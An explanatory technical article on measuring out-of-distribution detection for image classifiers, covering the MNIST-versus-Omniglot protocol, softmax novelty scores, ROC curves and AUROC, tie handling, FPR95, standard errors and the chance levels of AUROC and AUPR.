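# Measuring out-of-distribution detection with ROC curves when the novel inputs come from another dataset

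## The experiment: a classifier meets a second dataset

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes in a machine-learning model's training data. For example, a program that reads handwritten digits returns a digit even when the image shows a letter or a smudge. A detector, which can be separate software or a second use of the same model, flags such images so that a person or a fallback system can handle them.

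Researchers usually test an out-of-distribution detector by training a classifier on one dataset, feeding it images from another, and checking how well a numerical score separates the two groups. They report the result as a ROC curve, which plots the fraction of novel images detected against the fraction of familiar images wrongly flagged, and as the area under that curve. A large area may or may not be a reason to trust the system in use, depending on what the experiment measured.

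An in-distribution input comes from the same source as the classifier's training data. A novel input, called out-of-distribution (OOD) in the literature, belongs to none of the classes the classifier was trained on.

### Ten outputs and no place for a letter

A classifier is a function that takes an input, here an image, and returns one class from a fixed list. Engineers fit it to labelled examples, adjusting the numbers inside a neural network until its answers mostly match the labels. For handwritten digits the list has ten entries, and the last layer of the network computes ten numbers called logits, one per digit. A larger logit means a better match between the image and that digit. The softmax function then converts the logits into ten positive numbers that add up to one:

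p(k) = exp(z(k)) / (exp(z(0)) + exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(9)))

Here z(k) is the logit for digit k. The classifier predicts the digit with the largest p(k). That largest value is the maximum softmax probability, and people often interpret it as the classifier's confidence.

Suppose the image is a letter from a foreign alphabet that looks a little like a 7. The logit for 7 is 3, the logit for 1 is 2, and the other eight are 0. Their exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and eight ones, which add up to 35.5. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives 57% for 7, 21% for 1, and just under 3% for each remaining digit. The classifier therefore predicts 7. It can't predict "none of these", because it has no output for that and the probabilities of the ten digits must sum to 1.

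Kliger and Fleishman (2018), in *Novelty Detection with GAN*, describe this as a gap in how people specify classifiers, because the usual requirements cover only inputs reasonably similar to the training data. To address it, they train a second network to generate artificial images and train the classifier to assign those images to an additional "fake" class. They then treat a high probability for that class as a sign of novelty.

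Most detectors keep the ten outputs unchanged and use them to compute a novelty score, which is higher for inputs more likely to be novel. The simplest score is one minus the maximum softmax probability. The letter above scores 0.43. A clearly written 7, with a logit of 10 for its own class and the same logits elsewhere, has a maximum softmax probability of 0.9993 and scores 0.0007. To turn scores into decisions, an operator picks a threshold and flags every input that scores above it. A threshold of 0.2 would flag the letter but not the digit.

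### The datasets

MNIST contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Each is a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image with a light digit on a dark background. Employees of the American Census Bureau and high-school students wrote the digits.

Omniglot holds handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. According to *Contrastive-to-Self-Supervised* (2026), it has 1,623 characters, each drawn by 20 different people, as black-and-white images of 105 by 105 pixels. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) explain in *The Omniglot challenge* that they built it to study one-shot learning, the ability to learn a new concept from a single example, so its use as a source of novel inputs came later.

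The notMNIST dataset follows the format of MNIST but contains printed letters. Yaroslav Bulatov extracted the letters A to J from publicly available fonts, which gives ten classes, as in MNIST. About 19,000 of the images were cleaned by hand, and roughly 500,000 more were not.

CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of photographs in the same format but divides them into 100 classes, including beavers and lawn-mowers. Krizhevsky notes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* that both are labelled subsets of one larger collection. Some classes in the two datasets are very similar. CIFAR-100 has a class for pickup trucks, which CIFAR-10 excludes from both "automobile" and "truck", so a pickup truck counts as novel to a CIFAR-10 classifier.

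### The protocol

The protocol comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2017. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". According to the survey, earlier work on anomalies in deep classifiers often relied on poor or proprietary data, and reusing well-known datasets made evaluation easier.

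Hendrycks and Gimpel were concerned that classifiers can fail silently. One of their examples is a medical diagnosis model that classifies with high confidence even in difficult cases that it should flag for a human. They wanted standard tasks and measures for testing detectors, and they offered the maximum softmax probability as a baseline score. In the same paper, they applied the idea to film reviews, news stories and speech recordings, and separately asked whether the score reveals a classifier's ordinary mistakes. They wrote that later researchers could choose their own datasets and architectures, provided they compared each new method with the softmax baseline on the same classifier.

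In the MNIST and Omniglot version, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier, a plain network with three layers of 256 units, on the MNIST training images for 30 passes through the data. It got 1.69% of the test digits wrong. The in-distribution inputs are the 10,000 test digits, which played no part in training.

The second dataset has to fit the network's input, which is a list of 28 × 28 = 784 brightness values. Omniglot images are too large, and they have dark strokes on a bright background, the reverse of MNIST. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) describes inverting MNIST to look more like Omniglot. Hendrycks and Gimpel changed Omniglot instead. Their code, copied in the notebook *MNIST Softmax Stats*, replaces each pixel value with one minus that value and shrinks the image to 28 by 28. Without the inversion, a detector could separate the two groups by the brightness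 of the background and ignore the shapes. For photographs from CIFAR-10, the experimenters remove the colour and rescale the images.

The code also keeps only 15 alphabets because, according to a comment, the others have characters that look like digits. A vertical stroke from some alphabet may be indistinguishable from a handwritten 1, and labeling it novel would penalize the detector for an ambiguity in the data. But the selection removes some of the hardest cases, and images from a camera in a post office would not be filtered this way.

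Next, the experimenters run both groups through the classifier and record one novelty score per image. In the notebook, this gives 10,000 scores for digits and about 9,200 for Omniglot characters. They discard the class labels, such as which digit an image shows or which alphabet a character comes from, and keep only each image's score and a tag marking it as in-distribution or novel. They then measure how well the scores separate the in-distribution images from the novel ones.

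Researchers differ on whether to keep misclassified digits in the in-distribution group, and the notebook computes results both ways. They also differ on the size of the groups. *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (2021) uses every image from the smaller test set and an equal number chosen at random from the larger. It also replaces the classifier with a generative model, which learns what the training images look like without using their labels. The protocol still applies because it works with any method that returns one number per image.

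The experiment is also easy to extend to more datasets. *A Novel Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection Approach for Spiking Neural Networks* (2022) trains networks on four small greyscale datasets in turn, including MNIST, and tests each network against six other datasets. Kliger and Fleishman pair CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100. A second dataset may not fairly represent the novel inputs that a system would encounter in use.

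In all these versions, the detector's builders should use no novel images before the test, whether to train the classifier, choose the score or set any adjustable number in the score. Kliger and Fleishman explain that with examples of both groups, novelty detection reduces to ordinary two-class classification, and that in practice nobody has the novel examples in advance. A network trained to tell MNIST from Omniglot might do so perfectly and still fail to detect printed letters as novel.

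### 91% confidence in random noise

Hendrycks and Gimpel warned about their own score. They fed their MNIST classifier images of Gaussian noise, in which every pixel is an independent random number, and it gave its top digit a probability of 91% on average. Such images contain no digit, so a sensible classifier might give each digit about 10%.

The exponential in the softmax explains how this can happen. If nine logits are equal and the tenth is larger by 4.5, the tenth class gets e^4.5 / (e^4.5 + 9), or about 91%. Only the differences between logits matter, so logits of −20 for nine digits and −15.5 for the tenth, which might reflect a poor match with every digit, also give 91%. Doubling the lead to 9 raises the probability to 99.9%. Uniform outputs are therefore rare, even for inputs that resemble nothing in the training data. The CIFAR-100 classifier's top probability on noise averaged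 77%, even though it had a hundred classes.

Read as a probability of being right, then, the number is badly wrong. A detector does not need to read it that way, because it only compares one image with another. The notebook, a separate run whose figures differ slightly from those in the paper, reports these averages for the MNIST classifier:

| Images | Mean maximum softmax probability | Standard deviation |
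|---|---|---|
| MNIST test digits | 99.5% | 3.8 points |
| notMNIST letters | 93.8% | 12.7 points |
| Gaussian noise | 91.7% | 14.4 points |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, greyscale | 88.4% | 16.9 points |
| Uniform noise | 88.1% | 15.0 points |
| Omniglot characters | 86.6% | 17.9 points |

The maximum softmax probability averages 91.7% for noise, which would be high for a hard digit, but 99.5% for test digits. The average novelty scores are 0.083 for noise and 0.005 for digits, a ratio of almost eighteen. Suppose a noise image has a maximum softmax probability of 0.92 and a digit has 0.995. Any threshold on the novelty score between 0.005 and 0.08 flags the noise and accepts the digit, even though both probabilities are close to 1. Squaring every probability would change the numbers but not the order of the images.

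The digits score higher because of how the classifier is trained. Training lowers a penalty that shrinks as the probability of the correct digit approaches one, so it pushes the logits apart on images that look like the training digits. It also pushes them apart on other images by accident, usually by less. This isn't guaranteed, and the standard deviations in the table are large enough that many individual novel images must score like digits. According to a comment in the notebook, detection also fails if the noise is a hundred times stronger, because such an input puts too much energy into the network. The logits then grow with the input, and so do the gaps between them. The comment's description of that case as unrealistic is fair for scanned handwriting, but Hendrycks and Gimpel observed the higher scores for digits on particular inputs and did not derive them from the softmax.

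### Which group counts as positive

We choose to call the novel group "positive". A true positive is then a novel image that the detector flags, and a false positive, or false alarm, is an in-distribution image that it flags.

Many papers do the reverse. Kliger and Fleishman use the 10,000 MNIST test images as positive examples and the Omniglot and notMNIST images as negative ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel report some of their measures both ways, under the headings "In" and "Out". Score formulas also vary. *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) uses minus the maximum softmax probability and flags an image when this exceeds a threshold. This ranks images exactly as one minus the probability does, because adding one to every score doesn't change their order. *Igeood* (2022) uses the probability itself and flags an image when it is at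 or below the threshold.

The choice of positive class changes what the published rates mean. If a threshold flags 500 of 10,000 digits and 7,360 of 9,200 Omniglot characters as novel, then with novel inputs as positive, the true positive rate is 80% and the false positive rate is 5%. With digits as positive, the true positive rate is 95%, the share of digits accepted, and the false positive rate is 20%, the share of Omniglot characters accepted. A false positive is therefore a digit flagged as novel in the first case and a novel image that the detector missed in the second. The area under the ROC curve stays the same if an author swaps the groups and also reverses the sign of the score. Swapping the groups alone changes an area of A to 1 − A.

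## The ROC curve and the area under it

A detector scores each image and flags it as novel if the score is above a threshold t, so the mistakes it makes depend on t. The detection rate D(t) is the share of novel inputs it flags, and the false-alarm rate F(t) is the share of in-distribution inputs it flags. Lowering t can raise both rates but can't reduce either, because every image already flagged stays flagged. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots D(t) against F(t) as t moves from high to low. The name comes from the radar engineers who developed the curve during the Second World War.

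Hendrycks and Gimpel decided against using accuracy, the share of all images that the detector sorts correctly, because a detector can reach high accuracy by always guessing the larger group. Accuracy also requires a threshold, and the right threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

### A curve from ten images

Suppose five MNIST digits have novelty scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, and five Omniglot characters have scores of 0.03, 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60. Only the gaps between neighbouring scores matter when choosing thresholds, because moving the threshold within a gap flags the same images. Ten scores leave eleven distinct settings:

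| Threshold | Digits flagged | Characters flagged | F | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.07 | 2 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.04 | 3 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.025 | 3 | 5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.015 | 4 | 5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Joining the points gives a staircase from the bottom left of the plot to the top right. The curve goes up by 0.2 when the threshold passes a character's score and right by 0.2 when it passes a digit's. A perfect detector would flag all five characters before any digit, so its curve would go straight up and then straight across, and the area under it would be 1. Scores unrelated to novelty give a curve near the diagonal and an area near 0.5.

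The AUROC is the area under this staircase, which is made up of five columns, each 0.2 wide. Their heights are 0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1, which add up to 4, so the area is 0.2 × 4 = 0.80.

### Why the area is a probability

Counting pairs gives the same number. Five digits and five characters make 25 pairs of one digit and one character. A pair is in the correct order if the character has the higher score. The digit at 0.40 scores below two characters, the digits at 0.10 and 0.05 each score below four, and the digits at 0.02 and 0.01 each score below all five. That makes 2 + 4 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 20 correct pairs, and 20/25 = 0.80.

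To see why the two calculations must agree, suppose there are n digits and m characters, with no two scores equal. The curve moves right only when the threshold passes a digit's score, so each column of the staircase belongs to one digit and has a width of 1/n. The column's height is the detection rate at that threshold, which is the share of characters that score higher than the digit. Its area is therefore the number of those characters divided by m × n. Adding the areas gives the number of correct pairs divided by the number of all pairs, which is the chance that a randomly chosen character outscores a randomly chosen digit.

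With unlimited images the columns become infinitely thin and the sum becomes an integral. If f(t) is the probability density of the in-distribution scores, then

AUROC = ∫ D(t) f(t) dt

This averages, over all possible in-distribution scores t, the chance that a novel input scores higher than t. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, emphasise that the argument needs no assumption about the shape of either distribution. They trace the result to Green and Swets, who studied experiments in which a person sees or hears two stimuli, one of them pure noise, and must pick out the other. The area equals the share of correct picks. A deployed out-of-distribution detector has a harder task because it receives one image at a time, with no guarantee that exactly one of every two is novel.

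The number of correct pairs is the Mann-Whitney U statistic, and U divided by m × n is the AUROC. Wilcoxon's version adds up ranks instead. When all ten scores are sorted from lowest to highest, the characters take places 3, 6, 7, 9 and 10, which sum to 35. If the characters had the five lowest scores, their ranks would sum to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. The difference, 20, is the number of correct pairs. Programs use ranks because sorting is faster than comparing every pair, and the full MNIST and Omniglot experiment has 10,000 × 9,200 = 92 million pairs.

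The connection also gives a significance test. If the scores had nothing to do with novelty, all 252 ways of arranging five characters among ten places would be equally likely, and 19 of them (7.5%) would give at least 20 correct pairs. The result from ten images could therefore easily be luck. Hendrycks and Gimpel ran the Wilcoxon test on their full experiments and found that luck could not plausibly explain the areas. For MNIST against Omniglot, the maximum softmax probability reached an AUROC of 96%, or about 88 million correctly ordered pairs. In a footnote, they suggest reading 90% and above as excellent and anything below 60% as failure, though they call this scale debatable and imprecise.

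### What leaves the area unchanged

Strictly increasing rescalings of the scores don't change the ROC curve. Squaring the ten scores above turns 0.40 into 0.16 and 0.60 into 0.36, but doesn't change their order. A threshold of 0.0225 on the squared scores flags the same images as a threshold of 0.15 on the originals. The AUROC therefore can't measure whether a score of 0.1 means a 10% chance of novelty.

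This applies only to changes in the final score. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) alter the image slightly and divide all the logits by a number called the temperature before they apply the softmax function. Dividing by the temperature can change which of two images has the higher score. Suppose one image has logits of 6 and 5 and eight zeros, and another has a logit of 4 and nine zeros. At a temperature of 1, their maximum softmax probabilities are 72% and 86%, so the first image looks more novel. At a temperature of 1,000, one of the values Liang and colleagues use, the probabilities are 10.049% and 10.036%, so the second image looks more novel. This happens because at a high temperature the top probability depends on how far the top logit exceeds the average of all ten, whereas at a temperature of 1 a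 second logit close to the top one lowers it sharply.

The proportion of novel inputs in the test set doesn't affect the area either, because each rate uses only one of the groups. Copying every Omniglot image ten times would turn 20 correct pairs out of 25 into 200 out of 250, which is the same fraction. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) test with one novel input for every five in-distribution ones, while Hendrycks and Gimpel use groups of roughly equal size for MNIST. That difference alone would not change an AUROC, but it greatly affects what fraction of the flagged images are novel.

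The AUROC also depends on the composition of the novel group. When the novel images come from several sources, the overall AUROC is the average of the separate AUROCs, weighted by each source's share of the images. Hendrycks and Gimpel's MNIST classifier scored 96% on Omniglot and 85% on the printed letters of notMNIST. A novel group drawn half from each would give 90.5%, and an experimenter could get any figure between 85% and 96% by changing the mix.

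Counting pairs also explains why the area stays the same when the two groups swap roles and the scores change sign. A character with a score of 0.60 ranks above a digit with 0.40. With the signs reversed, the digit has −0.40 and the character −0.60, so the digit ranks higher, as it should if digits are the positive class. The curve does change, because a point with a false-alarm rate F and a detection rate D moves to (1 − D, 1 − F), a reflection across the diagonal from the top left to the bottom right.

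### Tied scores

Rounding never reverses the order of two scores, but it isn't a strictly increasing change because it can make different scores equal. Suppose a program stores every score below 0.06 as zero. Three digits and one character then share the lowest score. When the threshold drops below zero, the detector flags all four at once, so the curve jumps from (0.4, 0.8) to (1, 1).

By convention, a straight line joins the two points. The area under that line is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so the total is 0.08 + 0.16 + 0.54 = 0.78. This is equivalent to counting each of the three tied pairs as half correct, which gives 18 + 1.5 = 19.5 correct pairs out of 25. According to Cleves (2002), in *Comparative assessment of three common algorithms for estimating the variance*, Bamber proved in 1975 that the straight-line area always equals the Mann-Whitney count.

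A program that sorts the scores and moves one image at a time can get the area wrong here, because the order of files on disk would decide how it breaks the tie. The area is 0.84 if the tied character comes first in the list, since the curve then goes up before it goes right, and 0.72 if the digits come first.

Such ties are likely with softmax scores. If the top logit exceeds the other nine by 20 each, the other nine classes have a combined probability of about 2 in 100 million. The usual 32-bit number format can't represent a value that close to 1, so the computer rounds the top probability to exactly 1. A confident classifier may give this score to thousands of digits and to some of the novel images. An experimenter can avoid most of these ties by adding up the nine small probabilities instead of subtracting the large one from 1, because the format represents numbers near zero much more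 finely than numbers near one.

Hanley and McNeil's main example shows the effect of a coarse scale. One reader rated 109 CT images from 1, definitely normal, to 5, definitely abnormal. The 58 normal and 51 abnormal images form 2,958 normal–abnormal pairs, and in 310 of these both images got the same rating. Counting each tie as half a correctly ordered pair gave an area of 0.893, while a smooth curve fitted to the same ratings had an area of 0.911. Ties lower the area when finer scores would have put more than half of the tied pairs in the correct order, as in the rounding example above.

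### FPR95, a single point on the curve

Many papers report FPR95 alongside the AUROC. FPR95 is the share of novel inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. It equals 1 minus the detection rate at the point on the curve where the false-alarm rate is 5%. The earlier threshold that flagged 5% of the digits and 80% of the Omniglot characters gives an FPR95 of 20%.

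FPR stands for "false positive rate", which makes sense only when in-distribution inputs are the positive class, as Liang and colleagues define it. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same abbreviation but treat novel inputs as positive. They set the threshold to detect 95% of the novel inputs, or 8,740 of the 9,200 characters, and report the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged as novel. This is normally a different point on the curve, so two papers' FPR95 columns may not be comparable. An operator can find the threshold that accepts 95% of digits using digits alone, but needs a sample of novel inputs to find the one that detects 95% of them.

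FPR95 depends on a single threshold, which the 95% rule selects, and the rest of the curve has no influence on the result. Nobody has to choose a cut-off such as 0.2 by hand, and rescaling the scores leaves FPR95 unchanged. Authors sometimes describe it as threshold-free. Liang and colleagues list it first among their measures and later call AUROC "also a threshold-independent metric", which seems to put both in the same category. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, say that their version represents performance "at one strict threshold". In diagnostic medicine, McNeil and Hanley (1984) had already discussed the false-positive ratio at a fixed true-positive ratio as a way to summarise a curve, and shown how to put confidence limits around a single point.

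The two measures can rank novel datasets differently. Liang and colleagues applied the maximum softmax probability to a network trained on CIFAR-100. The AUROC was 82.0% against cropped photographs from TinyImageNet and 84.1% against uniform noise, so the noise looked slightly easier to detect. Yet FPR95 was 66.6% for the photographs and 98.2% for the noise. This can happen if the noise images have scores in a narrow band, above most of the CIFAR-100 images but below the most novel-looking 5% of them. Most pairs are then in the correct order, but a threshold that flags only 5% of the CIFAR-100 images lies above nearly all the noise.

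Liang and colleagues also report a "detection error", the average of the share of in-distribution inputs flagged, which is fixed at 5%, and the share of novel inputs accepted, which is FPR95. It therefore adds no information to FPR95. For example, an FPR95 of 34.7% gives a detection error of (5 + 34.7)/2, or about 19.9%.

### How much the area varies by chance

Another sample of digits and characters would give a slightly different AUROC. The 92 million pairs aren't independent, because each digit appears in 9,200 of them. If one oddly written digit gets a high novelty score, thousands of pairs can be in the wrong order.

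Hanley and McNeil's formula for the standard error, the typical size of the chance variation, takes this into account. For an area A, with m novel and n in-distribution inputs,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (n − 1)(Q2 − A²)] / (mn)

Here Q1 is the probability that two random novel inputs both outscore the same random in-distribution input, and Q2 is the probability that one random novel input outscores two random in-distribution inputs. If the pairs were independent, both would equal A² and only the first term would remain. Q1 and Q2 can be counted from the data, but Hanley and McNeil found that they depend mostly on A. For exponentially distributed scores, they are A/(2 − A) and 2A²/(1 + A).

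For an area of 0.96 with 9,200 characters and 10,000 digits, these give Q1 = 0.923 and Q2 = 0.940. The standard error is 0.0015, and a 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from about 0.957 to 0.963. Treating the pairs as independent would give a standard error about 70 times smaller. Halving the standard error requires four times as many images in each group.

With the ten images from the start of this section, the standard error is 0.15. The interval would then run from 0.51 to 1.09, although no area can exceed 1. Hanley and McNeil's simulations showed that estimates near the upper limit are skewed towards 0.5, so a symmetric interval fails when the sample is small or the area is very close to 1, and they recommend an asymmetric one instead.

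*Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) gives a method that estimates the variation from the scores without assuming a distribution. For a single curve, the calculation starts with the share of digits that each character outscores. In the example these shares are 0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1, with a variance of 0.06. The calculation then takes, for each digit, the share of characters that outscore it, and these five shares also have a variance of 0.06. Dividing each variance by its group's size and adding the results gives 0.012 + 0.012 = 0.024. The square root is 0.155, close to the 0.15 from the formula.

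Cleves compared Hanley and McNeil's method, DeLong and colleagues' method and Bamber's method on simulated data, with 5,000 repetitions for each combination of settings. With continuous scores and at least 25 cases per group, the three gave similar answers. When Cleves restricted the scores to four, six or eight values, Hanley and McNeil's method usually overestimated the variation, and the other two did better. Softmax scores with many ties fall between these cases, which is a reason to prefer DeLong and colleagues' method for them. But Cleves used at most 150 cases per group and drew all the underlying scores from bell curves.

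### Comparing two detectors on the same images

Suppose two detectors, tested on the same 19,200 images, have areas of 0.960 and 0.963, each with a standard error of about 0.0015. If they had been tested on separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.0021, and a gap of 0.003 could easily arise by chance.

But a sloppy 7 that looks novel to one detector probably looks novel to the other. When the sample contains many such digits, both areas fall together, and their difference changes less than either area does. For standard errors SE1 and SE2 and a correlation r between the two areas,

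SE(difference)² = SE1² + SE2² − 2r × SE1 × SE2

With a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference drops to about 0.0009. The same gap is then more than three standard errors wide, so chance is an unlikely explanation. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) gives a table for finding this correlation from the correlations between the ratings, assuming that the scores follow normal distributions. DeLong and colleagues estimate it from the data instead. In their method, one can subtract the two detectors' shares for each image and compute the variance of the differences.

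Pairing also affects how many images an experiment needs. Hanley and McNeil calculated that detecting a difference between areas of 0.825 and 0.90 with 80% probability takes 176 cases from each group for each curve. They warn that this figure applies only when the curves come from separate samples. A paired experiment usually needs fewer cases.

### Retrained classifiers and other datasets

All these intervals describe how much the results would vary if someone collected new digits and new Omniglot characters and ran them through the same trained network. Training starts from random weights and visits the images in random order, so a second network trained the same way will score the images somewhat differently. A larger test set makes the measurement of one network more precise but doesn't measure this variation between networks.

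AUROC can vary widely between training runs. In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) trained agents to play a video game and used the randomness of an agent's choice of action as the novelty score. Scenes from levels outside the agent's training set counted as novel. The eight agents that learned to play well were each tested on about 20,000 scenes, and their AUROC ranged from 0.5155 to 0.7605. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.004 for a test of that size, though this figure is rough because successive scenes in a game resemble each other. Sampling the scenes can therefore hardly explain the range. The training levels also differed between agents, so the range doesn't isolate the effect of the random starting point.

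The remedy is to train several networks and report how much their areas differ. Hendrycks and colleagues average their main results over ten runs. An average alone doesn't show how far below it a single network might fall, and a user would install a single network.

The area also varies with the choice of novel dataset. For Hendrycks and Gimpel's MNIST classifier, it was 96% with Omniglot and 85% with notMNIST, and the standard error of each area is below 0.3 percentage points. Testing on more Omniglot characters would narrow the interval around 96% but would not move it closer to 85%. An experimenter can't simply calculate a standard error from the areas for five datasets, because that assumes the datasets were drawn at random from the novel inputs the system might encounter. Researchers mostly pick datasets because they are well known and easy to download.

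## What a random detector scores, and what it means to score lower

A random detector gives scores that are independent of whether the input is novel. It could, for example, ignore the image and return a random number. Its result on a measure is that measure's chance level, which is 50% for the AUROC and 95% for FPR95. For the AUPR, another common measure, the chance level depends on the make-up of the test set.

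### The diagonal and FPR95

Suppose a random detector draws every score uniformly between 0 and 1. At a threshold of 0.7, it flags about 30% of the MNIST digits and about 30% of the Omniglot characters. Moving the threshold changes both percentages equally, so D(t) equals F(t) and every point of the ROC curve lies on the diagonal. The region under the diagonal is a triangle with base 1 and height 1, so its area is 0.5. Counting pairs of one character and one digit gives the same answer, because both scores come from the same distribution, so either is equally likely to be higher, and ties count as half.

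A random detector has an FPR95 of 95%, because the threshold that accepts 95% of the digits also accepts 95% of the characters. An FPR95 of 70% is better than chance, since the detector flags 30% of novel inputs where a random one would flag 5%. The chance level is also 95% under the reversed definition, which sets the threshold to detect 95% of novel inputs, because a random detector then flags 95% of in-distribution inputs too.

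A detector can beat chance on one measure and do worse than chance on another. In Liang and colleagues' test of a CIFAR-100 network on uniform noise, for example, the AUROC of 84.1% is far above chance, but the FPR95 of 98.2% is worse than chance.

### Precision, recall and the AUPR

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are novel. Recall is another name for the detection rate. If π is the base rate, here the share of test inputs that are novel, then

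precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls, and the AUPR is the area under it. For a random detector, D equals F, so they cancel in the formula for precision. The precision is then π, the share of positives in the test set, at every threshold. The curve is a horizontal line, and the AUPR is also π.

From the highest score to the lowest, the ten images from the previous section are two characters, a digit, two characters, two digits, a character and two digits. One common way to compute the AUPR is to average the precision each time the threshold passes a novel image. Here the precisions are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/8, and their average is 0.835, compared with a chance level of 0.5.

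If we include every digit ten times, the detector and its ranking of the images don't change, and the AUROC stays at 0.80. But there are now 50 digits and 5 characters, so the precisions become 1, 1, 3/13, 4/14 and 5/35. The AUPR drops to 0.53 and its chance level to 5/55, or 0.09.

The chance level is only approximate in a very small test. If five digits and five characters are ranked in random order, the expected average precision is about 0.61 rather than 0.5, because precision is 1 at the top rank when a character comes first. With 19,200 images, the difference is less than 0.05 percentage points.

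### Why the baseline must be printed

Hendrycks and Gimpel added the AUPR because they considered the AUROC less than ideal when one group is much larger than the other. They computed it with each group in turn as positive and printed the chance level beside each result. For the MNIST classifier and the maximum softmax probability, the percentages are:

| Novel inputs | AUROC | Chance | AUPR, digits positive | Chance | AUPR, novel positive | Chance |
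|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot characters | 96 | 50 | 97 | 52 | 96 | 48 |
| notMNIST letters | 85 | 50 | 86 | 50 | 88 | 50 |
| CIFAR-10, greyscale | 95 | 50 | 95 | 50 | 95 | 50 |
| Gaussian noise | 90 | 50 | 90 | 50 | 91 | 50 |
| Uniform noise | 99 | 50 | 99 | 50 | 98 | 50 |
| All, pooled | 91 | 50 | 76 | 20 | 98 | 80 |

The last row has an AUPR of 76% or 98%, depending on which class counts as positive, from the same scores on the same images. The 76% is 56 points above its chance level of 20%, while the 98% is only 18 points above its chance level of 80%. Without these chance levels, the detector would look mediocre by the first figure and almost perfect by the second. Dividing each gain by the largest possible gain gives 70% and 90%, which still differ because one measures how pure the accepted group is and the other how pure the flagged group is.

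The pooled test set may omit the uniform noise. The printed baseline of 20% implies about four novel images for each digit image, although the table lists five novel sets of roughly 10,000 images each. The pooled AUROC also suggests this omission, since the five separate AUROCs average 93%, and the average without uniform noise is 91.5%.

Comparing AUPRs across experiments is riskier still. Three of Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests have an AUPR of 88%:

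| Positive group | Other group | AUPR | Chance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs of scenes, and noise | 88 | 24 | 96 |
| notMNIST letters | MNIST digits | 88 | 50 | 85 |
| Words from newspaper articles | Words from weblogs | 88 | 86 | 61 |

The newspaper test uses a program that labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Newspaper words make up 86% of the test set, so a random detector would score 86%. The detector in this test scored 88%, two points above chance.

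### How little it takes to beat chance

A random detector rarely scores exactly 50%. For m novel and n in-distribution inputs without ties, the standard error of its AUROC is

SE = √((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

Hanley and McNeil's formula gives the same result for an area of 0.5, apart from rounding. With 10,000 images in each group, the standard error is 0.0041, or about 0.4 percentage points. An AUROC above 50.8% is therefore statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

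With 20,000 test images, an AUROC of 51% would be 2.4 standard errors above chance, so a significance test would usually distinguish the detector from a random one. But the detector would have little practical use. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 5% of the digits would flag only about 5.4% of the novel images. Even Hendrycks and Gimpel's weblog test, with its AUROC of 61%, gave a highly significant result. With test sets of this size, a significant result shows only that the scores carry some information.

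### Constant scores, untrained networks and file sizes

Other detectors that have learned nothing can behave quite differently from a random one. The simplest gives every image the same score. All pairs are then tied, the ROC curve consists of the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the line between them, and the AUROC is exactly 50% in every repetition. But every threshold either accepts all images or flags all of them, so none accepts exactly 95% of the digits, and an FPR95 of 95% exists only on the line between the two points. If a program breaks ties by the order of the files, a constant score can get an AUROC of 0% or 100%.

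A neural network with random weights is a fixed function of the image, so it isn't a random detector. Its output may depend on brightness, contrast or the amount of empty background. If two datasets differ in these respects, their scores can differ too.

In their video-game experiment, Sedlmeier and colleagues also saved each agent's network after its first training update, when it had learned almost nothing. The same novelty score gave AUROCs of 0.7056 to 0.7844 for these early networks and 0.5155 to 0.7605 for the fully trained ones. An AUROC of 0.75 in this test is therefore no evidence that training taught the network to recognise familiar scenes. The early network's AUROC is a better baseline for that claim than 0.5.

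Compressed file size is an even simpler score. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) resized every image to 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, compressed it losslessly using formats such as PNG, and divided the resulting number of bits by the image's 3,072 values. A plain black background compresses well, while random noise hardly compresses at all.

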